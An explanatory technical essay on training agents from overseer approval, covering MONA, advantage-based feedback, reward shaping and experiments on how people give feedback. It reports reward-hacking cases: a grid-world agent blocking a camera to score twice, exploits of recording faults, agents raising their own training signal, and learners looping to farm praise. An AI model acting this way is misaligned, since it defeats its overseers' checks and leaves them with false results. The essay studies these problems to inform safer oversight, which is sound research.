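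Ross and Bagnell also have a version of AggreVaTe that samples a state, such as one the expert would visit, tries an action there, and lets the learner finish. They show that the learned policy competes with any policy that visits roughly the sampled states. If the samples in the L/R tree came only from the overseer's play, they would never include the state after R, so the guarantee would not cover the plan of R followed by d. Policy iteration finds this plan because it assumes training in every state, including those the agent currently avoids.

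### Evidence from language models

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compared choices of $\mu$ for models that solve mathematics problems. They score each step of a solution by how much it changes the chance that another model, which they call the prover, reaches the correct answer. This score is the advantage $A^\mu$, with the prover as $\mu$, and they add it to the reward for a correct final answer. The scores come from automatically checked solutions, so this is evidence about the choice of $\mu$ and not about human judgement.

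Using the trained model as its own prover gains nothing. The policy gradient then uses $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the step scores. Because the baseline cancels, the step scores change only the size of the average update.

A very strong prover is not much help either. It can still solve the problem after the model merely restates the question, so that step scores zero, and so do many useful steps. A very weak prover fails after any step. Setlur and colleagues found that the best provers could succeed after a good step but not after a bad one, and some of these were weaker than the model in training. With step scores from suitable provers, reinforcement learning needed five to six times fewer samples than with outcome rewards alone, and accuracy was more than 6% higher.

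This is a practical argument against always wanting the most capable overseer to judge a step by how they would continue from it. $Q^*$ is the ideal score for an agent that will play perfectly afterwards. But it can give about the same score to a step that makes the rest easy and one that leaves all the work still to do, and that difference matters for an agent that will make mistakes.

### Brilliant moves and exploits

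The proofs above apply to whatever reward the scores are based on. If that is the recorded reward, policy iteration ends with R and d whether d is a brilliant move or exploits a recording fault, because the table is the same in both cases. If d is brilliant, the people who set the task get a result worth 10 that the overseer would never have achieved. If d is an exploit, they get −20, whereas an overseer who judged by $Q^H$ and stopped after round 1 would have left them with 6.

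An overseer who recognises the exploit can score d at −20. In MONA, the approval must be −30, because the recorded reward of 10 is added to it. The agent then prefers c after R, so R is worth only 2 in the next round, and policy iteration ends with L and b, the best plan by the true rewards. The overseer can also intervene one move earlier, by not crediting R with what d would bring. The agent would then have no incentive to play R, though it would still play d if it landed in the state after R.

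Judging by $Q^H$ has this effect even if no one recognises the exploit, because the overseer would never play d. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of constructing approval, and for this reason they rank predictions based on the overseer's own continuation among the safest and most restrictive. They accept that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

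But the protection depends on $H$ staying the same. If the overseer sees the agent score 10 with d and decides to play it too, $Q^H$ for R rises to 10, and the agent will switch to R as it does in round 2 of policy iteration. People who learn from the systems they supervise will sometimes pick up good moves this way, and sometimes exploits they mistake for good moves.

### How accurate the scores must be

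Farquhar and colleagues' two theorems assume exact values, which no human overseer can supply. The lemma bounds the loss from inexact ones. If each score is within $\epsilon$ of the true $Q^H$, the highest-scoring action is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the truly best one. Its true advantage is therefore at least $-2\epsilon$, and over $T$ steps the agent falls short of the overseer by at most $2\epsilon T$. Errors that don't change which action scores highest cause no loss. In the tree, L leads R by 2 under $Q^H$, so errors smaller than 1 can't change the opening move.

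An agent that acts greedily on nearly correct values can still do much worse than the best possible policy. Sun and colleagues construct a problem in which state values are off by $\epsilon$ and the greedy agent's shortfall is on the order of $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or about 99 times the error when $\gamma = 0.99$. The small errors reverse the ranking of the actions, so the agent repeatedly chooses the worse one.

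Their remedy is to optimise real costs over $k$ steps and rely on the expert's values only after that. The loss is then at most on the order of $\gamma^k\epsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$, or about 9.5 times the error for $k = 10$. But this makes the agent less myopic. In the L/R tree, $k = 2$ is enough for it to discover R followed by d from the recorded rewards alone.

Farquhar and colleagues observed this trade-off in a small grid world with two boxes. The agent earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and collect the reward twice. The researchers computed approval from the values of a policy that pushes in a single box as intended. With exact values, the myopic agent also pushed in one box, while agents with a longer optimisation horizon learned to block the camera. When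 the researchers added noise to the values, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some horizon without blocking the camera.

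## Judging each action alone or adding approval up over time

An overseer's scores can train an agent in two ways. Myopic training updates each action using only its own score. The alternative treats the scores as rewards, so an action also gets credit for the scores of later actions. The two differ little in code. To train neural networks with MONA, Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to the reward, and run a standard policy gradient update. With whole episodes, the same scores and update would train the agent to maximise the total over the episode.

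In the L/R tree, this decides which plan the agent learns:

| Path | Recorded return | Sum of $A^H$ | Sum of $Q^H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, a | 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| L, b | 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| R, c | 2 | −2 + 0 = −2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| R, d | 10 | −2 + 8 = 6 | 2 + 10 = 12 |

An agent trained on each $A^H$ score alone chooses L first, because 0 is more than −2, and then chooses b. An agent trained on the sum of the scores chooses R and then d, for a total of 6. The overseer gives R the same −2 in both cases, but the second agent accepts that loss because d then scores 8.

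### Why summed advantages bring back ordinary RL

In every row of the table, the sum of $A^H$ is the recorded return minus 4, the return the overseer would earn playing alone. This is Sham Kakade and John Langford's 2002 performance difference lemma, with the overseer as the policy $\mu$.

Each advantage is the change in expected return from letting the agent make one more move before the overseer takes over. For the path R, d, replacing the overseer's L with R lowers the return from 4 to 2 (−2), and then replacing c with d raises it from 2 to 10 (+8). The advantages sum to the return minus $V^H(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so a policy that maximises the sum also maximises the recorded return. An agent that sums $A^H$ is therefore doing ordinary RL on the recorded rewards.

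The same result also follows from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards the agent for moving to states of higher potential. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, write the new reward as

$$\bar r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

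Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policies unchanged. Over an episode, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains, provided final states have a potential of zero. If the potential is $V^H$, the right-hand side becomes $Q^H(s,a) - V^H(s)$, which is $A^H(s,a)$. An advantage score is thus the recorded reward plus a shaping term, and summing the scores over an episode cancels that term except for the starting state's potential.

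Summing cancels the overseer's opinion of any state along the way, however strong or mistaken, which is awkward for oversight. Suppose the overseer thinks the state after R is a disaster and values it at −100. R now scores −104, and no myopic agent would play it. But d then scores 10 − (−100) = 110, so the total for R and d is still 6. The overseer can still change the total by overriding the recorded reward. If they treat d as worth −20 and keep their usual value of 2 for the state after R, d scores −22, the path totals −24, and the summing agent plays L and b.

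### Scores for which adding up changes nothing

The two methods agree if each score is exactly the current policy's advantage, $A^\pi$. Shah and colleagues prove this for E-COACH, which credits every action with all later scores in the episode. After discounting, the action at step $t$ receives

$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma A^\pi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) + \gamma^2 A^\pi(s_{t+2},a_{t+2}) + \dots$$

The advantages of a policy's own actions average zero in every state. The later terms in the sum therefore average zero whatever state the first action leads to, so adding them to that action's own score does not change the expected update.

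Suppose an agent chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state of the tree. After R it earns 6 on average, so c and d have advantages of −4 and +4, which average 0. Under $A^H$, c and d score 0 and +8, which average +4. Adding this later score to R's own raises R from −2 to +2, while L rises only from 0 to +1. The agent now shifts towards R, as it would in ordinary RL, since $Q^\pi$ is 6 for R and 5 for L. In general, the summed $A^H$ scores average $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^H(s)$, so the overseer's values serve only as a baseline.

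Exact $A^\pi$ scores do not protect against d under either method, because both follow the policy gradient of the recorded return. Summing only adds noise. R's own advantage is +0.5, but adding the later score makes its credit either 4.5 or −3.5. The cancellation of later scores also depends on the overseer scoring the agent's current policy. Scores based on an older policy $\mu$ are $A^\mu$, and their later terms need not average zero.

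Optimal advantages, $A^*$, also give the same result whether the agent judges each action alone or adds the scores up over time, but for a different reason. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the best action in each state has an $A^*$ of zero and every other action has less. No path can total more than zero, and an agent that always takes the top-scoring action gets exactly zero, so it also maximizes the total. This holds for any discount factor and for any scores whose maximum is zero in every state.

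$A^H$ fails this condition wherever the agent can do better than the overseer. In the tree, b scores +2 and d scores +8. An agent that sums approval over time has a reason to plan ahead for these positive scores, which occur at exactly the moves the overseer would not have made.

### Turning approval into an equivalent reward

Richard Ngo showed in 2020 that one can also work backwards. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, there is a reward function that makes a summing agent behave as a myopic agent would with $M$:

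$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The reward $R$ for each action is its approval $M(s,a)$ minus the discounted value of the highest approval available at the next step. If the episode ends, nothing is subtracted. Suppose the most the agent can earn from the next state onwards is $\max_{a'} M(s',a')$. Once discounted, this exactly cancels the subtraction, so action $a$ is worth $M(s,a)$ in total. $M$ is therefore the optimal action value for $R$.

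With $M = Q^H$, L earns 4 − 6 = −2 and R earns 2 − 10 = −8. The final moves keep their scores of 4, 6, 2 and 10. L followed by b totals 4, while R followed by d totals 2, so the summing agent now plays L and b. The conversion works because it subtracts d's score of 10 from R's reward before the agent reaches d.

Potential-based shaping links Ngo's reward to the result about $A^*$. Using $\max_{a'} M(s,a')$ as the potential of each state turns the reward into $M(s,a) - \max_{a'} M(s,a')$. Its maximum over actions is zero in every state, which is the condition Knox and colleagues need.

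Ngo used the conversion to argue that myopic training is not inherently safer, since every approval function has a corresponding reward function in ordinary RL. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted the mathematics but asked why anyone would want to convert approval into rewards. Approval directly indicates which action the agent should prefer. The conversion undoes this credit assignment, so the agent has to redo it. In the tree, the overseer scores L at 4 from the start, but an agent trained on the converted rewards can recover that 4 only after learning that b is the best reply to L. Ngo agreed that the agent would learn faster with myopic training in this case.

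Alex Turner objected that the converted rewards have to depend on actions as well as outcomes. Suppose a sales agent can win the same contract with an honest claim or a misleading one, and the resulting state is the same either way. An overseer can approve of one claim and not the other, but a reward for the contract alone would be the same for both. Turner thinks this matters because the usual reasons for expecting a reward maximiser to seek power concern rewards for outcomes. Any policy, even one that picks its actions at random, maximises some reward that depends on actions, so we can infer little about how dangerous an agent is from the fact that an equivalent reward exists.

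The conversion shows that a discount factor of zero is not enough to make an agent safe, because safety also depends on the scores. It is less convincing as a reason to prefer rewards. To calculate the −8 for R, someone has to know the best score available after R, so they must already have scored d. This is often impractical in a large action space.

As Ngo pointed out, the equivalence also assumes that the agent can't influence its own training signal. Suppose the agent finds a way to add 5 to what it receives for d, while the penalty for R stays at −8. R and d now total 7, more than the 4 for L and b, so the summing agent opens with R. The myopic agent would still play d in the state after R, but it doesn't open with R because its scores for the opening moves have not changed.

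### Approval mistaken for reward

In myopic training, the overseer can add the same number to every score in a state without changing training on average. If the agent instead sums scores over time, that number can change which actions it prefers. Suppose the agent in the tree has a third opening move, "wait", which gives a reward of −1 and leads back to the start. Its $Q^H$ is 3 and its $A^H$ is −1, and a myopic agent prefers L under either kind of score. Each wait lowers the total by 1 for an agent that sums $A^H$ but raises it by 3 for one that sums $Q^H$, so without a time limit or discounting, the agent that sums $Q^H$ never stops waiting.

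In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. Of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, so some loop of actions is likely to earn a net positive score each time round. Without discounting, repeating that loop forever is worth more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. Discounting may not prevent this, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a loop that earns 0.5 per step is still worth 50.

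To test this, they took models of the feedback from 19 people who had trained the car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to get up one of them. They then trained new agents on each model's predicted rewards with different discount factors. With $\gamma = 1$, the agents for all 19 models never reached the top within the limit of 400 steps, the worst possible result. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same happened for 18 models. For every model, the agent trained with $\gamma = 1$ earned more predicted human reward per episode than the one trained with $\gamma = 0$, even though it failed at the task. Many of the agents drove well early in training and got worse as they learned to maximise the total reward.

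The trainers in this test had taught myopic agents, and they might have scored differently if they had seen an agent exploit their praise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, therefore also let people train agents that looked further ahead. In simple tasks, making the task continuing, so that reaching the goal no longer cut the agent off from later reward, reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. Agents then learned successfully from human reward without being myopic. But the bias towards praise caused problems again, even in continuing tasks, when the agents updated nearby states more often than distant ones, as learners in complex tasks may have to.

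Even simple scores can have this problem. Shah and colleagues consider a trainer who gives 1 for an action that matches an intended policy and 0 for any other. They argue that an agent maximising the sum learns the intended policy, but their proof assumes that the 1s continue forever. If the episode instead ends at a goal one step away, finishing earns a single 1. Repeatedly stepping away and back earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth more than finishing if $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. E-COACH nevertheless learned well from such scores in their test in a 10-by-10 grid world.

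That test also shows the opposite mistake, treating rewards as approval. The myopic algorithm TAMER did badly when its feedback was the one-step reward, because that reward contained no information about the future.

Knox and colleagues study a subtler version of the problem. In their setting, people compare short clips of behaviour by how close each comes to the best possible decisions, but the developers assume that people prefer the clip with more reward. The function the developers fit as a reward function is therefore an estimate of $A^*$. Summing an exact estimate would do no harm, but a learned estimate has errors, so its highest value in a state may be slightly above or below zero. Comparisons between clips of equal length also do not determine its overall level, as with the reward models used in RLHF.

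The researchers generated preferences by computer for 90 small grid worlds and compared agents that took the top-scoring action with agents that maximised the sum of scores. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the difference was in the direction expected from the loops' totals. If some loop had a positive total, the summing agent avoided ending the episode, and if every loop had a negative total, it always ended it. Including clips that continued past the end of an episode brought the highest scores closer to zero, because these clips tie the scale to states where nothing more can happen.

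Summing the estimated advantages also had a benefit. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from them than from the true rewards, because each score already contained information about the future. Knox and colleagues still recommend taking the top-scoring action, which is simpler and can't introduce a bias for or against ending an episode.

The single-response RLHF behind early chatbots, including ChatGPT, ignores the scores of later replies in a conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, which are meant to be added up, but makes sense if they are advantages. A developer who later adds up the same scores over a whole conversation may get a chatbot that behaves differently. For instance, if most acceptable replies score above zero, the sum favours long conversations.

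### Horizons between one step and a whole episode

An agent can also rely partly on approval and partly on later rewards. Cheng and colleagues start with a guess $h(s)$ at the value of each state, which they call a heuristic, and choose a mixing coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They then change both the reward and the discount factor:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

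With $\lambda = 0$, the agent is myopic and depends on the heuristic $h$ for everything beyond the next reward. This is MONA's objective with $h$ as the approval. With $\lambda = 1$, the heuristic has no effect and the agent does ordinary RL.

In the L/R tree with $h = V^H$, L followed by b is worth $4 + 2\lambda$ and R followed by d is worth $2 + 8\lambda$. These are the same formulas as for an overseer who is unsure who will continue, with $\lambda$ in place of $p$, so the agent again switches to R when $\lambda$ is above one third.

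Cheng and colleagues designed their method to speed up learning. A shorter horizon makes the problem easier but biases the agent towards the heuristic's errors, so they raise $\lambda$ towards 1 as training goes on. In five simulated robot tasks, the method generally learned faster than the standard algorithm it was based on. Potential-based shaping with the original discount factor did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest that shaping changed the scale of the rewards, and that the algorithm kept using the original long horizon when a shorter one would now have been enough.

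The heuristic doesn't have to come from a good policy. In an example with a chain of ten states, the values of a random policy were a better guide than those of a short-sighted policy that got more reward from the starting state, because the random policy's values rose and fell in the same places as the optimal values.

For someone worried about faulty rewards, what Cheng and colleagues call bias may be the reason to use the method. If d exploits a recording fault, the overseer's values protect the agent only while they have enough weight, and raising $\lambda$ to 1 removes that protection. A low $\lambda$ above 0 gives limited protection, because a large enough recorded reward can still outweigh the overseer's values. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent still opens with L when d records 10, but it switches to R if d records more than 24. With $\lambda = 0$, no recorded reward for d makes it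 switch.

Farquhar and colleagues propose a sharp cut-off instead. Their M-step version of MONA counts the recorded rewards in full for a fixed number of steps, ignores later rewards, and adds approval once for what follows. For their grid world, however, they describe adding approval to the reward at every step and then optimising over the chosen horizon. If approval is a state's value, this counts the same prospects several times, as summing $Q^H$ does. The grid-world results for longer horizons, where agents learned to block the camera, may therefore not carry over exactly to the version that adds approval once.

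Looking an extra step ahead doesn't always help an agent collect more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample, with no approval involved, in which the agent chooses once between an upper and a lower path and then collects three rewards. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and earns 91, the most possible. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and earns −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one. The upper path has the higher first reward, but the lower path has the higher total after two rewards, and the upper path has the higher total after all three.

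A cut-off of more than one step also doesn't fully isolate the agent from later rewards. Suppose the agent always optimises over two steps. Its first move depends on what it expects to do at the second step, and training has shaped its second move using the reward at the third. So a reward outside the first move's window can still influence that move indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be less dangerous than optimising for the later reward directly, but they think its effects are hard to predict. A one-step horizon avoids this problem because the objective for each move includes none of the agent's later moves.

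## What people's feedback measures

Whether training should add scores up or use each one alone depends on what people mean by their feedback. Feedback could express a reward, an action value, an advantage, or a judgment of whether the action was correct. Few people have any of these in mind when they press a button marked "good", so researchers have tried to infer which one they are giving from patterns in the feedback, especially how it changes as the learner improves.

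### Four ways to read praise

Early systems treated feedback as reward. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, asked 13 people to train a simulated robot to move its left arm in step with its right. Pressing a key gave +1 or −0.5, which the program added to the reward from the task. An ordinary critic then learned from the total. People seemed to give less feedback when they also had to steer the robot with their own arm muscles. A learner that counts feedback as reward would then receive less praise, even if its trainer was just as satisfied.

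TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted score, which assumes that people already account for the future when they give feedback. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) considers this equivalent to learning $Q^*$ directly from the trainer, and contrasts it with policy shaping, a 2013 method that treats feedback as a label for whether the action was optimal. The label may be wrong, so the learner has to weigh the evidence. Suppose a trainer's verdicts are right 80% of the time, independently of each other, and exactly one of two actions is correct. If the trainer praises an action once, it is 80% likely to be correct, and if the trainer praises it three times, it is 98% likely. Repeated praise makes the learner more certain that the action is optimal, but does not raise its estimate of how good the action is.

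COACH uses feedback as the advantage $A^\pi$, which compares the action with what the learner usually does. To see how the predictions differ, take a state with three actions worth 2, 4 and 6, and assume the agent plays perfectly everywhere else. Early in training it always takes the worst action in this state, and later it always takes the best:

| Reading | Middle action, early | Middle action, late | Best action, early | Best action, late |
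|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ (TAMER) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Correctness (policy shaping) | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| $A^\pi$ (COACH) | +2 | −2 | +4 | 0 |

A reward would also stay the same throughout, and only the advantage depends on the learner's current behaviour. If feedback tracks the advantage, praise for the best action should fade as the agent adopts it, and the middle action should earn praise first and punishment later. MacGlashan and colleagues note that both patterns match established techniques of animal training. Earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as training goes on, but those people may have been tired. Fatigue can't easily explain why someone would punish an action they used to praise.

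### The virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

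After every step, participants moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Its labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, doing nothing (0), praise and treats. The dog followed a script, whatever feedback it got. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third round every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the scores for its first step:

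| Behaviour in rounds 1 and 2 | Sign expected under $A^\pi$ | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | positive | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | zero | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | negative | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step when the dog had been bad and punish it in the other two groups, even though the step was identical in all three. A trainer who reported $Q^*$, or whether the step was correct, should have scored it the same each time. The bad group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's history.

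The scores fit $A^\pi$ less well in the alright group. A dog that does what it always does has an advantage of zero, but people scored it well below zero. They may have been comparing it with the best route as well as with its own past. They may also have lost patience, since they had already watched the dog take the detour twice and nothing they did had changed its behavior.

It is also unclear how far ahead people were looking. The advantage of the first step depends on what the dog does next, and the examples showed bad dogs only on their usual route. If a bad dog took one step of the detour and then returned to its usual route, the step might gain nothing. People who praised the step may have taken it as a sign that the dog had changed. The label "bad" might also have made them more encouraging, whatever they expected the dog to do next. The experiment tests whether feedback changes sign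 in one small task, not whether the scores accurately estimate long-run value.

### COACH and TAMER on a robot

The same researchers also tried to teach TAMER the five behaviours that their TurtleBot had learned with COACH. It learned the three simple ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one of these, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. By the time the trainer had taught TAMER about the cylinder, it had forgotten some of what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course on the way back.

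MacGlashan and colleagues attribute TAMER's forgetting to the same effect that made the robot drive forward after one weak reward for staying put. COACH therefore suits a trainer who gradually reduces praise. But the experiment is little evidence of how most people train, because the robot's only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who reduced praise on purpose. The comparison also has no success rates. TAMER's other failure, when the trainer used the ball as a lure, has a different cause. TAMER cannot reinforce a long sequence of past actions with one score.

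### Praise as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, asked whether people give rewards for a learner to collect or as messages about what is correct. On a nine-tile grid, a virtual dog had to follow a four-step path around a garden to a house. In the first experiment, each of 39 people scored 24 separate moves, all by different dogs, on a scale from −1 (a shock) to 1 (treats).

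People who want the learner to maximise its rewards should avoid the positive circuits that Knox and Stone described, which are loops with a net positive score. But 36 of the 39 people produced at least one, even when their feedback was scored by their own judgement of which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would like. One six-step loop, which follows the path for three steps, cuts down through the garden and returns to the start, earned +1.20 on average. In a second group of 80 people, some saw only physical feedback, such as shocks and treats, and the others saw only verbal feedback. The results were much the same.

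These loops are also inconsistent with exact advantages. Without discounting, the state values cancel around a loop, so the advantages add up to the rewards collected along it. Walking in circles through a forbidden garden achieves nothing, so the total should be zero or less. The scores could still be advantages plus a bonus for each state. In myopic training, such a bonus would be a baseline that doesn't change which action is best.

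A baseline doesn't fix every trainer's feedback, though. Ho and colleagues sorted the participants by their patterns of feedback and found two large groups. In one, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. In the other, 16 people mostly judged whether the dog had stepped onto a permitted tile, so they also rewarded it for walking the wrong way along the path. If steps forwards and backwards earn the same praise, a myopic agent has no reason to prefer going forwards. The researchers suggest that these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go, which is a sensible way to teach but doesn't produce feedback that estimates long-run value.

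In the second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog for eight simulated days. The dog followed a script that took it from random moves to perfect performance on days six and seven. Praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.03 a day, but was still around 0.65 on the last day. In a longer version with 41 people, praise was still about 0.43 after seven perfect days. $Q^*$ and correctness labels would have stayed constant, while $A^\pi$ would have dropped to zero once the dog was perfect. The actual feedback was in between, and some of the decline could be due to fatigue.

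In the shorter version, people also gave more praise for correct steps nearer the house. This pattern fits action values if later rewards count for less, but not labels or optimal advantages, which are the same for every correct step. The longer version did not show this pattern clearly.

COACH needs trainers to know how the learner currently behaves, and one result suggests they might. People's daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its scripted ability, though their ratings of its improvement since the day before were much less accurate (0.44). However, these ratings concern overall skill, and a trainer needs to know what the learner will do in the particular situations that follow an action to judge that action's advantage.

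In the third set of experiments, 540 people trained learners that responded to their feedback. Some of these learners maximised total reward, while others inferred which behaviour the trainer wanted, much as policy shaping does. People could teach the second kind the whole task. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but they often walked up and down it to collect praise and never went into the house. Their trainers did not cut back the praise that these learners were exploiting. Learners that planned ahead using a model of the grid were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding these loops. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

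This is strong evidence against treating feedback as reward. It doesn't show that correctness labels are a better interpretation than advantages, because none of the learners used COACH. Related work on punishment also suggests that people care about what feedback communicates. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without imposing any loss on the offender to work as well as one that does impose a loss.

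### Regret or summed reward

When people compare clips of behaviour instead of scoring actions, developers usually assume that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones:

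$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a clip and the sum runs over its actions. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, but the steps towards the goal have no regret, while each step away has a regret of 2, for the step itself and the step needed to undo it. Most people would surely prefer the first clip.

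To test this, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and driving cost 1 or 2 per square. Bad driving was easy to spot in this game, but the best route was hard to find. After removing people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

They then measured how well each theory predicted people's choices, using a loss for which lower is better. The loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. A model would get a loss of 0.57 if it always gave a 57% probability to the choice people made. The equivalent probability is 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Regret therefore describes the choices better than summed reward does, but it leaves much about them unexplained.

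A more direct test supports the idea that people look beyond the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the vehicle's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. With small sets of preferences, reward functions fitted on the assumption that people judge clips by regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted on the assumption that people judge by summed reward. Both kinds of reward function did well with larger sets.

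Regret is the negative of the optimal advantage, which Knox and colleagues later warned developers not to mistake for reward. These preferences can't show whether people would use $A^*$ or $A^\pi$ during training, because the participants were not teaching anyone. The game also had no randomness, so good decisions and good prospects always went together. When luck is involved, a bad decision, such as buying a lottery ticket, can still lead to a good outcome.

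### The question changes the answer

People's feedback can also depend on how researchers ask for it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed some participants the summed reward of each clip and others its regret. Participants weren't told to use these numbers, but both groups' preferences moved significantly towards the quantity they were shown. Teaching people, in groups of ten, to calculate one of the quantities had the same effect.

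In practice, developers would have to teach people on one task and then ask them about another whose rewards nobody has written down. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by training people on the delivery game and then giving them a new game with a spaceship. People trained to use summed reward kept using it, but training in regret had no significant effect on preferences in the new game. The researchers suspect that the regret training was too tiring, and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. This matters for approval because an overseer is supposed to supply the far-sighted quantity, which here is regret. Written instructions to judge long-run merit may not be enough if another standard is easier to apply.

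### How much of a critic's job people do

People resemble a critic most clearly in considering where an action leads and judging it partly against the learner's past behaviour. The evidence that their scores equal $A^\pi$ is much weaker. In the dog experiments, people punished behaviour that had merely stayed the same and kept praising behaviour that was already perfect. Nearly half of one group rewarded steps in the wrong direction.

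These experiments also provide little evidence of how accurately people estimate value. The delivery game comes closest to testing this, because the researchers could calculate the true values, but participants only judged which of two clips was better. In a direct test, an overseer would score a step, the policy they had in mind would finish the task many times from there, and researchers would compare the average return with the score. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm AggreVaTe already collects data of this kind when an expert takes over from the learner. Such a test would be quick on a grid with nine tiles. Finishing a long software project from a given step could take days even once, and an overseer's forecast would be most useful for tasks like this.

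## Which errors in the overseer's judgment training exploits

Every overseer misjudges some actions, and many of these mistakes do little damage because they don't change which action scores highest. But training makes high-scoring actions more common, and an action can score highly either because it is good or because the overseer overrates it. A trained agent's actions are therefore more likely to be overrated than actions picked at random. This effect is well known in learned critics.

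### Why an actor favours what its critic overrates

Suppose three actions are each worth 0, and a critic's estimate for each is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.75, because it is +1 unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. With ten actions, the average is almost exactly 1. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this problem in 1993 for Q-learning, which uses the highest estimate in every update.

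An actor doesn't pick the highest estimate directly, because it changes its policy a little at a time. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that small steps lead to overestimates too. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy after a small update that follows the critic's estimates $\hat Q$, and let $\pi'$ be the policy after an equally small update that follows the true values $Q$. Averaged over states,

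$$\hat Q(\hat\pi) \ge \hat Q(\pi') \ge Q(\pi') \ge Q(\hat\pi)$$

The outer inequalities hold because each update is the best one by its own standard. The middle one holds if we assume that, on average, the critic doesn't underestimate $\pi'$. So the critic's estimate for $\hat\pi$, the policy the actor adopts, is at least as high as the true value, and usually higher.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training two simulated walking robots with a standard actor-critic algorithm. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns the robots later received, and the estimates were clearly too high. Such errors can compound when the critic overrates a poor action, the actor adopts it, and bootstrapping passes the inflated value back to earlier states.

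Their remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate when computing the critics' targets. In the three-action example, the highest of the three lower estimates averages about 0.16 instead of 0.75 if the critics' errors are independent. The lower estimate is usually too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates to overestimates because the actor avoids underrated actions, which keeps the error from spreading. In practice the errors are not fully independent, since both critics learn from the same data.

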